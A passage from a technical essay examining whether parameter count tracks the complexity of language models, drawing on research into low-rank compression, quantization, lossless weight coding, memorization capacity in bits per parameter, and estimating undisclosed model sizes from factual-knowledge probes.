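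Published compression figures can therefore mislead, because they usually give the parameter ratio, r(m + n)/mn. At a ratio of 0.9, our square matrix has a rank of 1,843, so a 10 percent cut in parameters has removed 55 percent of its directions and 30 percent of its degrees of freedom.

### How far trained matrices are from low rank

Sundrani, Tudisco and Minervini (2025), in *Low-Rank Compression of Language Models via Differentiable Rank Selection*, truncated the matrices of several language models without retraining the weights. They used a variant of SVD that first scales each input by its typical size, so that truncation limits the error in a layer's outputs rather than in its weights. As a baseline, they cut every matrix to the same parameter ratio. Their own method used a short training run to choose which singular values to keep in each matrix.

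The table gives percent accuracy on four benchmarks. NQ-Open consists of factual questions with no answer options. Guessing would give 25 percent on MMLU, a set of exam questions, and about 50 percent on BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) and PIQA (everyday physical reasoning).

| Model | Parameter ratio | Choice of ranks | NQ-Open | MMLU | BoolQ | PIQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 1.0 | – | 26.0 | 41.3 | 77.8 | 78.1 |
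| | 0.9 | equal cuts | 3.4 | 26.3 | 56.3 | 67.7 |
| | 0.9 | learned | 22.1 | 37.8 | 77.3 | 78.1 |
| | 0.8 | learned | 13.5 | 29.3 | 71.4 | 75.1 |
| Llama-3-8B | 1.0 | – | 29.0 | 62.1 | 81.3 | 79.7 |
| | 0.9 | learned | 19.6 | 44.8 | 71.9 | 77.7 |
| | 0.8 | learned | 8.6 | 24.8 | 53.5 | 74.1 |

Cutting every matrix equally, at a ratio of 0.9, destroyed most of Llama-2-7B's factual recall. The learned ranks did far better, largely because they left many matrices alone. Training put most of the cuts in the early layers and in the query and key matrices, which attention uses to compute how relevant tokens are to each other, and left the feed-forward matrices, which hold most of the parameters, largely uncompressed. A model's average compressibility therefore obscures the fact that a large majority of its weights are not close to low rank.

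Some skills declined more than others. At a ratio of 0.8, Llama-2-7B had lost half its score on factual questions but only three points on physical reasoning (PIQA). Testing on PIQA alone would therefore suggest that many of the parameters were redundant. Llama-3-8B lost more than Llama-2-7B at both ratios. Its much longer training may be one reason, but its key matrices are also smaller to begin with, so there was less to cut where cutting does little harm.

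Sundrani and colleagues also found that keeping the largest singular values is not always best. At a ratio of 0.8, a version that could keep any singular values beat one restricted to the largest on every benchmark. As with small weights in pruning, a small singular value can still matter if the inputs often point in its direction.

At deeper cuts, low-rank compression does much worse than pruning. *1+1>2* (Zong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared methods that keep 50 percent of the parameters, without retraining. On six multiple-choice tasks, Llama-2-7B scored 67.0 percent uncompressed, 63.7 after pruning with SparseGPT, and 38.1 after low-rank compression with SVD-LLM. Guessing would score about 37.5. Low-rank compression reduced Qwen2.5-7B's score from 70.8 to 36.1. The comparison slightly favours pruning because it ignores the storage needed to record which weights survived, but one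 extra bit per weight could hardly explain a 25-point gap.

### What the spectrum can predict

Researchers often summarise a matrix's singular values by its stable rank, the sum of their squares divided by the square of the largest. It is 1 if there is only one nonzero singular value and equals the ordinary rank if all the nonzero singular values are equal. Xu (2026), in *Predicting LLM Compression Degradation from Spectral Statistics*, tested whether such statistics predict how much accuracy a model loses when compressed, using Qwen3 and Gemma3 models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters. The best simple predictor was the average stable rank multiplied by the share of parameters kept. For one compression method, predictions for cases left out of the fit correlated with the actual losses at 0.89 for attention layers and 0.84 for feed-forward layers.

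These are the best results from a search over 42 formula templates and four compression methods. For plain truncation across all layers, the best correlation was only 0.28, and it was even weaker for perplexity. Xu interprets the product as the aggressiveness of the compression times the matrix's resistance to it. This does not fit the formula well, because the share of parameters kept falls as compression becomes more aggressive.

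A low stable rank also doesn't mean that a matrix has few important directions. Suppose a matrix has one singular value of 10 and 4,095 singular values of 1. Its stable rank is 4,195/100, or about 42, but truncating it to rank 42 would discard 97 percent of the sum of its squared singular values. Stable rank is still useful for comparing similar matrices.

### Low-rank weights, low-rank updates and low-dimensional activations

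The weights of language models are mostly not low-rank, as the truncation results show. The activations (the numbers that layers pass to each other) and the change that fine-tuning makes to the weights are often low-rank, but neither fact makes the weights simple. People often call language models "low-rank" without saying which of the three they mean.

Fine-tuning trains a finished model further for a narrower purpose. LoRA, a popular method, keeps the original matrix W fixed and trains only two thin factors, B and A, whose product is added to W. At rank 8, the factors for a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix have 65,536 numbers, or 0.4 percent of the matrix. This update is simple, but adding it does not make the model any simpler. If W has rank 4,096, W + BA still has a rank of at least 4,088.

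The idea that updates need few numbers goes back to work on intrinsic dimension. In 2018, Li and others proposed training a network inside a random low-dimensional slice of its parameter space:

θ = θ₀ + Pz

Here θ₀ is the list of all d starting weights, P is a fixed random matrix with d rows and k columns, and z is a list of k numbers, the only ones that training adjusts. The intrinsic dimension is the smallest k at which the network reaches 90 percent of the performance of ordinary training. For a 199,210-parameter network that read handwritten digits, it was about 750.

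Aghajanyan and others applied this to fine-tuning in 2021. They trained only 200 numbers and brought RoBERTa, a language model with hundreds of millions of parameters, to 90 percent of its full performance on one task, judging whether two sentences have the same meaning. Some bounds on generalisation also use such short descriptions of an update.

The 200 numbers describe only where to move from θ₀, which contains everything RoBERTa learned about English beforehand. They measure how much a task adds to what the model already has, like the random tickets in reinforcement learning. They don't measure the complexity of the whole model. Aghajanyan and others also found that larger pretrained models tended to have lower intrinsic dimensions, so using intrinsic dimension that way would tend to rank larger models as less complex. In the digit network, by contrast, θ₀ was random and a seed could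 regenerate it, so 750 numbers do specify a network that performs the task at 90 percent of the usual standard.

*Lillama* (2024) reported, in agreement with earlier studies, that the activations of transformer layers are closer to low rank than the weights are. *Mixtures of Subspaces for Bandwidth Efficient Context Parallel Training* (2026) found low stable ranks for the outputs of the query, key and value matrices in every layer of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Mabrok (2026), in *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models*, estimated that the activations of six models with up to 1.5 billion parameters occupy only 1 to 3 percent of the available dimensions, or 10 to 30 dimensions in a layer 1,000 numbers wide. This estimate is for a curved surface, however, which can bend through all 1,000 dimensions, just as a coiled wire is one-dimensional but extends through three. Truncation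 can only restrict activations to a flat subspace, so it cannot take full advantage of the surface's low dimension.

Low-dimensional activations can coexist with full-rank weights because a matrix acts only on the inputs it receives. If all the inputs to a 4,096-column matrix lay in a 100-dimensional subspace, its behaviour in the other 3,996 directions would never matter, and its outputs for 100 independent inputs from that subspace would determine all its other outputs. This is why recent low-rank methods minimise the error in a layer's outputs on sample inputs, as SparseGPT does. *Activation-Informed Pareto-Guided Low-Rank Compression for Efficient LLM/VLM* (2025) notes that minimising the error in the weights instead can cause a dramatic loss of performance, since the weights of some layers have no low-rank structure. But a simplification based on sample inputs holds only for similar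 inputs, and inputs in a different language or on a different subject could use directions that the sample left out.

Low-rank weights do not guarantee low-rank activations. For example, ReLU turns the matrix with rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1), which has rank 1, into the matrix with rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), which has rank 2. *Robustness via Deep Low-Rank Representations* (2018) describes the same effect in a trained network. Even with truncation to rank 100 just before a ReLU, the activation matrix after it had full rank, and its first 100 directions accounted for only 94 percent of the variance.

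### Rounding the weights

Quantization keeps every weight but rounds each to the nearest point on a grid. In the simplest scheme, the grid points are whole-number multiples of a step size, and the computer stores the whole number for each weight. Four bits are enough to store the whole numbers from −7 to 7. If the largest weight in a matrix is 0.08 in absolute value, the step size is 0.08/7, or about 0.0114, and rounding changes no weight by more than about 0.0057.

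Outliers cause most of the error in quantization. If the same matrix contained a single weight of 0.8, the step size would have to be ten times larger, and every weight below 0.057 in size would round to zero. *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness* (Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping, 2025) describes the usual remedies, which are to handle outliers separately and to divide the weights into small groups, typically of 128, each with its own scale. A 16-bit scale for each group of 128 adds an eighth of a bit per weight.

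Rounding and pruning are closely related tests of a trained network, and the second-order formula for the rise in loss applies to both. GPTQ, the rounding method used in most of the experiments below, takes its compensation step from the pruning method Optimal Brain Surgeon. Removing one bit roughly doubles the step size, so the rise in loss should grow about fourfold as long as the changes to the weights are small.

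Developers can round the weights after training (post-training quantization) or prepare the network for rounding during training (quantization-aware training). Post-training quantization takes less computation, and developers usually try it first. In quantization-aware training, the network computes its outputs with rounded weights from an early stage, while the training program keeps a precise copy of each weight to accumulate small changes. Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024) point out in *Scaling Laws for Precision* that this method does not reduce the computation needed for training, because the matrix multiplications still run in high precision. Its benefit is that the network can learn weights that still work well after rounding.

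Kumar and colleagues trained 465 language models at different precisions and found that precision and parameter count can substitute for each other. Their fitted formula gives a model with N parameters of P bits each an effective parameter count of

N_eff = N(1 − e^(−P/γ))

where γ is a constant that they fit to the data. If γ were 2.5, for illustration, the factor in brackets would be 0.70 at 3 bits, 0.80 at 4 bits and 0.96 at 8 bits. Halving the precision from 8 bits to 4 would then cost as much as removing a sixth of the parameters. *1-Bit Wonder* (2026) uses a similar formula for models trained at low precision. In both, "effective" means equivalent in loss to a full-precision model of that size, so the count is not an estimate of design content.

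### How few bits are enough

At 8 bits, most benchmarks show almost no loss. *70% Size, 100% Accuracy* (Zhang, Sui and colleagues, 2025), which advocates compression without rounding, lists some exceptions. In blind comparisons by users, an 8-bit version of Llama-3.1-405B was rated 1277 for coding, against 1293 for the original. On the usual scale for such ratings, users would prefer the original about 52 percent of the time. A small 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model fell from 48.8 to 44.3 percent on mathematics, science and coding problems, although in that case the developers had also rounded its activations.

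Four bits per weight often work well too. Gong and colleagues tested a 4-bit Mistral-7B that scored within 0.1 points of the 16-bit original, so the other twelve bits made almost no difference on those tasks. This is much stronger evidence of redundancy than truncation or structured pruning has produced in language models, but the redundancy is within each weight, and the 4-bit model has as many weights as the original.

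Below 4 bits, post-training quantization becomes unreliable. In *Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs*, Ouyang and colleagues (2024) applied GPTQ to Pythia models saved at different points in training. Rounding the 12-billion-parameter model to 3 bits did negligible harm to copies trained on up to about 100 billion tokens, but visibly harmed later ones. At 2 bits, the harm appeared earlier in training and was worse.

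Networks trained with coarse weights from the start can use even fewer bits per weight. In 2024, Ma and others trained language models whose main weight matrices contain only the values −1, 0 and 1, so each of these weights takes log₂ 3, or about 1.58, bits. They reported that from about 3 billion parameters upwards, these ternary models matched 16-bit models of the same size trained on the same data. Three billion ternary weights take at most 4.8 billion bits, compared with 48 billion for the 16-bit version.

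If that result holds generally, a network with a tenth as many bits could match the performance of a 16-bit network, even though rounding the 16-bit network's own weights that far would ruin it. Post-training quantization measures how precisely one set of weights must be stored, but a different set may produce the same behaviour with far fewer bits. However, the ternary models in that comparison were trained on about 100 billion tokens, which is little by current standards, and the amount of training may matter a great deal.

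### Whether longer training uses up the redundancy

If training gradually fills the weights with information, rounding should do more harm to models that have trained for longer. Kumar and colleagues found exactly this in models with 30 to 220 million parameters, trained on up to 26 billion tokens. They fitted the extra loss after rounding to P bits as

δ ≈ C · (D^a / N^b) · e^(−P/c)

where D is the number of training tokens, N is the number of parameters, and the other letters are fitted constants. Since a and b came out similar, the damage depends mainly on the number of tokens per parameter. For a model that will later be rounded, there can even come a point where further training makes the final product worse. Kumar and colleagues suggest as an intuition that longer training packs more information into the weights, so that disturbing them costs more.

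Ouyang and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from more than 1,500 rounded models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters. Their fit is

δ ≈ 0.017 · D^0.525 / (N^0.226 · P^5.50)

Doubling the training tokens increases the damage from quantization by 44 percent, while doubling the parameters reduces it by about 15 percent. Going from 4 bits to 3 multiplies the damage by 4.9, not far from the factor of four expected from the second-order formula. Going from 3 bits to 2 multiplies it by 9, as one might expect once the changes are too large for that formula to be accurate.

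If parameters and training tokens both increase tenfold, the loss added by quantization stays about the same in Kumar and colleagues' fit but doubles in Ouyang and colleagues'. Ouyang and colleagues also project that a 70-billion-parameter model would need over 17 trillion training tokens before rounding to 4 bits raised its loss by 0.29 bits per token. Their data stopped at 206 billion tokens, so this projection extrapolates more than eightyfold.

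Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues argue that both groups mistook the effect of the learning rate for an effect of the data. The learning rate controls how much the weights change at each training step, and developers normally reduce it towards the end. In many schedules it falls continuously, so a copy of the model saved later has been trained on more tokens and was also saved at a lower learning rate.

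Some developers now instead hold the learning rate constant for most of the run and cut it sharply at the end, which makes it possible to separate the effect of the learning rate from that of training length. SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters, trained this way on about 11 trillion tokens. Its rounding error rose early, stayed roughly flat for trillions of tokens, and jumped when the learning rate fell. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues then trained a model with 160 million parameters and ended the run at several points between about 10 and 100 billion tokens, reducing the learning rate before each stop. The final rounding error was similar in every case.

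They also repeated Kumar and colleagues' experiment. With the original schedule, the damage again grew with the number of tokens. With the constant-then-falling schedule, it did not grow at 160 million parameters and grew more slowly at 70 million. More tokens may therefore still increase the damage in very small models with very long training, but the effect is much weaker than the original fits implied.

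The timing is still consistent with a version of the filling-up idea. The loss also drops when the learning rate falls, so the network may start to depend on fine differences between weight values at this stage. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues measured the curvature of the loss and found that it rose sharply at the same time. With greater curvature, the same rounding error raises the loss more. Researchers have also studied this connection in the Pythia models using the local learning coefficient.

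But they also found results that do not fit a simple account of stored information. Models trained with a higher learning rate reached similar losses but tolerated rounding better. Averaging several copies of a model from late in training also improved its tolerance to rounding. Two networks with the same number of parameters and nearly the same performance can therefore need different numbers of bits per weight. Quantization measures how precisely the weights from a particular training run must be specified, which depends only partly on how much the network has learned.

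### Compression without rounding

Lossless compression can shrink a language model to about two-thirds of its usual size. Most developers store weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that divides each number into a sign (1 bit), an exponent (8 bits) and a mantissa (7 bits). The exponent gives the largest power of two no greater than the number's absolute value, and the mantissa gives the position between that power and the next.

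Zhang and colleagues counted how often each sign, exponent and mantissa value occurs in the weights of recent models. Signs and mantissas are spread almost evenly, so they cannot be compressed much. But only about 40 of the 256 possible exponents ever occur, and a few of them account for most of the weights. The entropy of the exponents, which is the smallest average number of bits needed to record each one separately, is about 2.6 bits. Adding 1 bit for the sign and 7 for the mantissa gives 10.6 bits per weight. By giving common exponents shorter codes than rare ones, they reduced Llama-3.1-405B from 812 to 551 gigabytes, or 10.9 bits per weight. The decompressed weights are identical to the originals.

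Tan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Approaching Shannon Bound with Lossless LLM Weight Compression*, found similar figures of 11 to 12 bits per weight for bfloat16 in models with 1.5 to 405 billion parameters. They also report that some 4-bit formats take up six to ten times more space than their entropy requires, which would put the entropy at about half a bit per weight. In these simple formats, outliers stretch the grid, so nearly all the weights round to the same few values. The better 4-bit and 8-bit formats, which use separate scales for groups of weights, exceed their entropy by only 10 to 30 percent. Low entropy can therefore just mean that crude rounding erased most of the differences between weights.

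The weights of an untrained network would take almost as many bits, so the 11 bits do not measure how much information each weight has learned. Developers usually draw the starting weights at random, often from a normal distribution. In such a distribution, about 27 percent of the weights are between one and two standard deviations from zero, 30 percent are between a half and one, and 19 percent are between a quarter and a half. The share then roughly halves with each smaller range. If each of these ranges has its own exponent, the entropy of the exponents is about 2.5 bits, almost the same as in trained models, and the whole weight would take about 10.5 bits.

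Randomly shuffling the weights in a trained matrix would stop the model from working, but it would not change how often each value occurs, so the entropy would stay the same. This kind of entropy doesn't reflect the positions of the values, and what the network has learned depends on those positions.

### Combining the methods

The best-known combined scheme is Deep Compression, which Han, Mao and Dally introduced in 2015. It has three steps:

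1. Prune the network and retrain the remaining weights.
2. Group the remaining weights into clusters, make all the weights in a cluster share one value, and retrain the shared values.
3. Give short codes to the cluster numbers and positions that occur most often.

This reduced AlexNet from 240 to 6.9 megabytes and VGG-16 from 552 to 11.3, again without loss of accuracy. The compressed AlexNet takes up about 0.9 bits for each of the original 61 million weights, or about 8 bits for each weight left after pruning, including the bits that store its position.

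Language models have not come close to this. Zong and colleagues replaced each matrix with the sum of a low-rank matrix and a sparse one, fitting the two parts by alternating between truncation and pruning. With 50 percent of its parameters, Llama-2-7B scored 65.2 percent on the six tasks, compared with 63.7 using SparseGPT and 67.0 for the original model. Their claim that Qwen2.5 can lose half its parameters with no drop in performance depends on further training. Without it, the 7-billion-parameter version fell from 70.8 to 68.7. The low-rank part had a rank of at most 128, which for a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix is about 6 percent of the original parameters. Trained matrices thus seem to contain a small low-rank component worth storing separately and a much larger remainder that truncation would destroy.

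Mozaffari reports that when Llama-2-7B is compressed eightfold, pruning, quantization and low-rank approximation each fail on their own, but combinations of them recover much of the accuracy. Removing half the weights and storing the rest in 4 bits nominally cuts storage eightfold, from 16 bits per original weight to an average of 2. Recording which weights were kept can take up to one more bit per original weight, which would reduce the saving to about fivefold, before counting the small corrective matrices.

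Multiplying the separate savings also overstates the total redundancy, because pruning and quantization remove some of the same information. Many of the weights that pruning deletes are so small that a coarse grid would round them to zero anyway, and a good code stores frequent zeros in very little space. On these figures, Llama-2-7B needs about 3 bits per original weight even with some loss of accuracy, more than three times as many as AlexNet needed with no loss.

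## The view that the count tracks how much a network can store

Besides looking for shorter descriptions of a trained network, as in compression, researchers can test how much a network can store by giving it more and more to memorize until it reaches its limit. The results are the best evidence for parameter count as a measure of complexity. Across networks of very different sizes, the amount of information that training can store in the weights grows roughly in proportion to the parameter count d, at a few bits per parameter.

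### Filling networks with random tokens

A model that can complete a sentence from its training data may have stored the sentence, or may just be good at English. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, avoided this ambiguity by training on data with no patterns to learn. Each training sequence consisted of 64 tokens picked uniformly at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. Specifying one of 2,048 tokens takes log₂ 2,048 = 11 bits, so each sequence contains exactly 704 bits, and no sequence helps to predict another. The measurement then works as follows:

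1. Train a model from scratch on n random sequences.
2. Add up −log₂ of the probability that the trained model gives to each correct token. The total is the code length, the number of bits in which a compression program using the model's predictions could record the data.
3. Subtract the code length from 704n. The difference is information about the data that must be in the weights.
4. Repeat with more sequences until the difference stops growing. Its largest value is the model's storage capacity.

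A model that has learned nothing gives every token a probability of 1/2,048, so the difference is zero. If training raises the probability of every correct token to one half, the code length of a sequence falls to 64 bits, and the model has stored the other 640 bits.

Morris and colleagues measured how much transformers, the standard architecture for language models, could memorise. Their models had one to eight layers and 100,000 to 20 million parameters. Each model memorised small datasets completely, but as the datasets grew, the amount it stored levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. A model with 6.86 million parameters stored 25.1 million bits, equivalent to about 36,000 sequences. Storage is only roughly proportional to parameter count. Across the sixteen network shapes they list, the ratio ranges from 2.86 to 3.94 bits per parameter, even though the parameter counts vary 85-fold.

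Training in 32-bit instead of 16-bit precision raised average storage only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, so doubling the size of the file added 9 percent to what the network could store. At these precisions, the parameter count d is a much better guide to storage than the limit of d × b bits (for weights of b bits each), because the networks stored less than a quarter of that limit.

These figures are lower bounds on capacity, since training may not find the best possible weights. The models stored less of the largest datasets, probably because they weren't trained for long enough. With 8 million sequences, they were trained on each sequence only about 256 times, and Morris and colleagues expect that they would have stored more with longer training.

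### Two bits of fact per parameter

People usually care whether a model has stored facts, not random strings. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on biographies of invented people, with randomly chosen birth dates, birth cities, universities, subjects and employers. A birth date was one of 67,200 possibilities, or 16 bits, and a university was one of 300, or 8.2 bits. One person's attributes come to about 48 bits, plus several more for the name. The wording varied between biographies and did not count towards the total. Allen-Zhu and Li used each model's accuracy to calculate the minimum number of bits it must have stored.

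Allen-Zhu and Li found that models of many sizes and shapes stored about 2 bits of facts per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit when each appeared 100 times. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters could store 14 billion bits of facts, which they believe is more than English Wikipedia and English textbooks contain.

Rounding the trained weights to 8 bits did no harm, but rounding them to 4 bits reduced the capacity to 0.7 bits per parameter, so the networks lost about two-thirds of the stored facts. By contrast, the 4-bit Mistral-7B lost only 0.1 points on twelve benchmark tasks. Allen-Zhu and Li had filled their networks close to capacity, whereas ordinary multiple-choice tests may require much less than the weights can store. How well a network tolerates rounding may therefore depend on how close it is to capacity, as well as on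 the learning rate.

Their results also indicate that the total parameter count is the right one to use for storage in mixture-of-experts models. A model with 32 experts that used only 8.8 percent of its parameters on each token had a capacity just 1.3 times lower than that of an ordinary model with the same total.

### What changes the constant

Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, adapted Morris and colleagues' method to small transformers with two layers and one attention head. These models stored only about 0.785 bits per parameter, much less than Morris and colleagues found. Song and Ye's models had to memorise one random label for each four-token input, whereas Morris and colleagues' had to memorise every token in a sequence. The architecture and training also differed, so the cause of the gap is unclear.

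Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, varied such factors one at a time. They trained LoRA adapters, the small low-rank updates described earlier, to memorise random 704-bit sequences while the rest of the model stayed fixed. When they trained all the weights of a 2.2-million-parameter model instead, it stored 3.95 bits per parameter, close to Morris and colleagues' 32-bit figure. The adapters on that model stored between 2.0 and 3.4 bits per trainable parameter, depending on several things:

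- **Length of training.** Measurements after 16,000 steps were 14 to 34 percent lower than after 256,000 steps, and were still rising slowly at the end.
- **Position in the network.** Adapters with about 37,000 parameters stored 3.06 bits per parameter in the feed-forward layers but 2.03 in the attention layers.
- **Rank.** Adapters on all the layers went from 2.39 bits at rank 1 to 3.40 at rank 16.

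The most revealing test used a frozen model with random weights. An adapter with 197,000 parameters stored only 0.71 bits per parameter on this model. The obstacle was the scale of the model's output, not the lack of features from earlier training. The random model could raise a token's score to at most about 3.8 while the other 2,047 scores stayed near zero. The largest possible probability was therefore e^3.8/(e^3.8 + 2,047), or about 2 percent, so even the best adapter could save only about half of the 11 bits needed to encode each token. Tan and colleagues then added one trainable number that multiplied all the scores, which more than quadrupled the capacity, to 3.23 bits per parameter.

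| Measurement | Material stored | Bits per trained parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Tan and colleagues, whole model | random tokens | 3.95 |
| Morris and colleagues, 32-bit training | random tokens | 3.83 |
| Morris and colleagues, 16-bit training | random tokens | 3.51 |
| Tan and colleagues, LoRA adapters | random tokens | 2.0–3.4 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li, 1,000 presentations | invented facts | 2 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li, 100 presentations | invented facts | 1 |
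| Song and Ye | random labels | 0.785 |

In theory, capacity need not be proportional to the parameter count. *On the Optimal Memorization Capacity of Transformers* (Kajitsuka and Sato, 2024) proved that a transformer can memorise labels for N sequences with only about √N parameters, ignoring logarithmic factors, if the inputs are far enough apart. A million random yes-or-no labels would then need about 1,000 parameters. But the labels contain a million bits, so each parameter would need about 1,000 bits of precision. The construction packs many labels into each parameter, much like the one-parameter sine model.

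*How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) reports experiments in which the smallest network dimension that allowed perfect memorisation grew only logarithmically with dataset size, which also looks far from proportional. For random data and a fixed precision, this cannot continue indefinitely, because the bits to memorise would eventually outnumber the bits in the weights. The figure of a few bits per parameter is therefore an empirical regularity in networks that ordinary training has filled to capacity, and does not follow from the architecture.

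### Memorisation and generalisation in bits

On real text, a model can shorten the code length of a training passage either by storing the passage or by learning the language. Morris and colleagues separate the two with a reference model, ideally a larger one trained on much more text. They define the unintended memorisation of a passage x as

−log₂ p_ref(x) + log₂ max(p(x), p_ref(x))

where p is the probability under the model being tested and p_ref the probability under the reference. If the reference needs 200 bits for a passage and the tested model needs 150, the model has memorised 50 bits. If the tested model needs 220, the figure is zero. Whatever else the model has learned about the data counts as generalisation. A model that gives the right value for 2^100, for instance, may have stored the answer or may be able to do the arithmetic, and a reference model that can do arithmetic would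 remove the second possibility from the count.

The division depends on the reference model, because a weak one would make ordinary knowledge of English look like memorisation. Morris and colleagues used two reference models, one the same size as the tested model and one stronger.

Morris and colleagues trained models on growing sets of 64-token passages from the web. At first, unintended memorisation grew with the dataset, and performance on new text worsened as the dataset approached the model's capacity. Once the data held more information than the model could store, unintended memorisation began to fall and the model got better at predicting new text. This is double descent, occurring as the dataset grows rather than as the network widens. The researchers suggest that a model with no room for separate passages has to use information that many passages share. The timing supports this explanation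 but does not prove it.

Song and Ye found that a network does not need to be short of storage capacity to generalise. They trained small transformers on division modulo a prime p, where numbers wrap around at p as hours do on a clock. For p = 113, half of all possible problems gives 6,328 training examples. Memorising their answers takes about 43,000 bits, which requires about 55,000 parameters at 0.785 bits per parameter. Some models with more than enough capacity to memorise their training data still learned the general rule straight away.

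Song and Ye attribute this to speed. The time a model took to memorise random labels rose exponentially with the share of its capacity that they would fill. By their fit, filling a tenth of the capacity takes about 37 passes through the data, and filling half takes about 3,100. A model with only a little spare capacity memorises so slowly that it finds the rule first. Larger models memorise quickly and may learn the rule much later, a delay known as grokking. Therefore, even when two networks both have room for the whole training set, one may start by memorising the answers while the other starts by learning the rule.

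### How far below the ceiling

Capacity limits what a network can store, but one cannot tell from the parameter count how much of that capacity is in use. The limit does imply that some large models cannot have memorised more than a tiny part of their training data. At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters can hold about 29 billion bits. Developers have trained models of this size on 15 trillion tokens, which leaves about 0.002 bits per token for storing the text.

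The room for individual facts may be much smaller still. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that the memory available for random facts is orders of magnitude below the raw parameter count, partly because training discourages pure memorisation and partly because structured knowledge takes up most of the space. Allen-Zhu and Li saw something similar in an experiment. When seven-eighths of the training tokens were junk, models shown each useful fact 100 times stored 20 times fewer of those facts. Marking the useful text with a special token reduced the loss to a factor of two, so the loss came largely from how training allocated the space.

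A larger model can store less than a smaller one if it is trained too little. In *When Graph Language Models Go Beyond Memorization* (2026), models learned to generate graphs, which are networks of points and links. A small model trained on 128 tokens per parameter memorised 32 percent of its training examples, while one with 3.4 times as many parameters, trained on only 9 tokens per parameter, memorised 20 percent. In another comparison, all the models trained for the same length of time, and memorisation increased with size.

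Two adapters with the same parameter count and the same skill can also store quite different amounts of information about their training data, depending on how they were trained. Tan and colleagues taught the same adapter three-digit addition in two ways, by showing it correct answers and by reinforcement learning. At equal accuracy, the adapter trained on correct answers stored about three times as much information specific to the training examples. When they planted two-digit secrets in the training answers, that adapter stored 92 percent of the secret bits, and the one trained by reinforcement learning stored none.

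### Counting features

Besides the amount of data a network stores, d can be related to the number of features it represents. A feature is a property of the input that a network detects, such as whether a text mentions a particular bridge. Networks seem to have many more features than units, and to represent each feature as a pattern across many units. This is called superposition, and it works because only a few features are active at a time. If a network only had to record which of m features are active, a number of units proportional to log m could be enough. A modest network might therefore seem able to contain an enormous number of features.

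Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, show that computing with features takes far more room than recording them. In their simplest argument, an architecture must be able to rearrange m features in any order, depending on its weights. There are m! rearrangements, and each needs different weights, so the weights must contain at least log₂(m!) bits, which grows like m log m. For 1,000 features, that is about 8,500 bits, or at least 2,100 parameters of 4 bits each. The argument makes no assumption about how the network works. Adler and Shavit prove a similar bound for networks that compute many logical ANDs of pairs of features, and extend the method to networks that make some errors.

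A matrix connecting n units to n units has n² parameters. With a fixed number of bits per parameter, a layer of n units can therefore compute at most on the order of n²/log n features, not exponentially many. Adler and Shavit also construct networks that come close to this limit. They conclude that parameter count is a good estimator of the number of features a network computes, and that the bound limits how far anyone can compress a model without losing some of its abilities.

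The result is weaker when applied to one trained network. It sets an upper limit on the number of features, so a network with many parameters may still compute few. The bound also applies to architectures that must be able to carry out any task in a large family. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes the limit on compression as a limit on retaining arbitrary behaviour. Behaviour that is not arbitrary can have a much shorter description. For example, a rearrangement that moves every feature one place along takes only a few words to specify, however many features there are. The connections between features in a real network may be far from arbitrary, and the counting argument cannot determine how arbitrary they are.

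### Inferring a hidden parameter count from facts

If the number of facts a network can store is proportional to its parameter count, one can estimate a model's size from how many facts it has stored. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, does this for models whose developers don't publish a parameter count. The test has 1,400 questions in seven levels of obscurity. Many ask for the year a little-known institution was founded, or for the field and one publication of a particular computer scientist. Li left out questions that a model could answer by reasoning, and later removed 89 that were ambiguous or had an answer known to be wrong.

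For 93 open models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, the share of correct answers, A, follows

A ≈ 0.159 · log₁₀ N + constant

where N is the parameter count. Every tenfold increase in size adds about 16 percentage points, and the line accounts for 91 percent of the variation in scores. For mixture-of-experts models, the total parameter count predicts the score better than the active count does, in line with Allen-Zhu and Li's experiment.

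Li estimates a model's undisclosed size by solving the equation for N. In tests that treated each open model in turn as unknown, the median estimate was off by a factor of 1.48, and 72 percent were within a factor of two. The 90 percent range extends about 3.2-fold in each direction. Because the scale is logarithmic, five extra points in score double the estimate. The worst overestimate put NVIDIA's Nemotron-70B, which has 70 billion parameters, at about 490 billion.

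Li estimates that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 has 4.7 trillion parameters, with a range from 1.5 to 15.1 trillion, down from 9.7 trillion in an earlier version of the work. Sturb and LawrenceC pointed out in *sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes* that the earlier version's scoring did not match Li's description of it, and Li has since revised both the scoring and the questions. The current scoring treats a refusal to answer as ignorance. Li's estimates for three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus fall from about 1.3 trillion to 538 billion and then 236 billion, which Li attributes to more frequent refusals, not smaller models.

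The questions themselves also do not require a large model. By Li's own estimate, a founding year contains about 9 bits. At that rate, all 1,400 answers come to 12,600 bits, which 3,500 parameters could store at 3.6 bits each. The method works only if the questions are a fair sample of everything a model has learned and developers train on broadly similar text. One commenter on Sturb and LawrenceC's critique doubts that developers will keep training on very obscure facts. If they stop, the method would increasingly underestimate model sizes.

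### Fewer parameters for the same score

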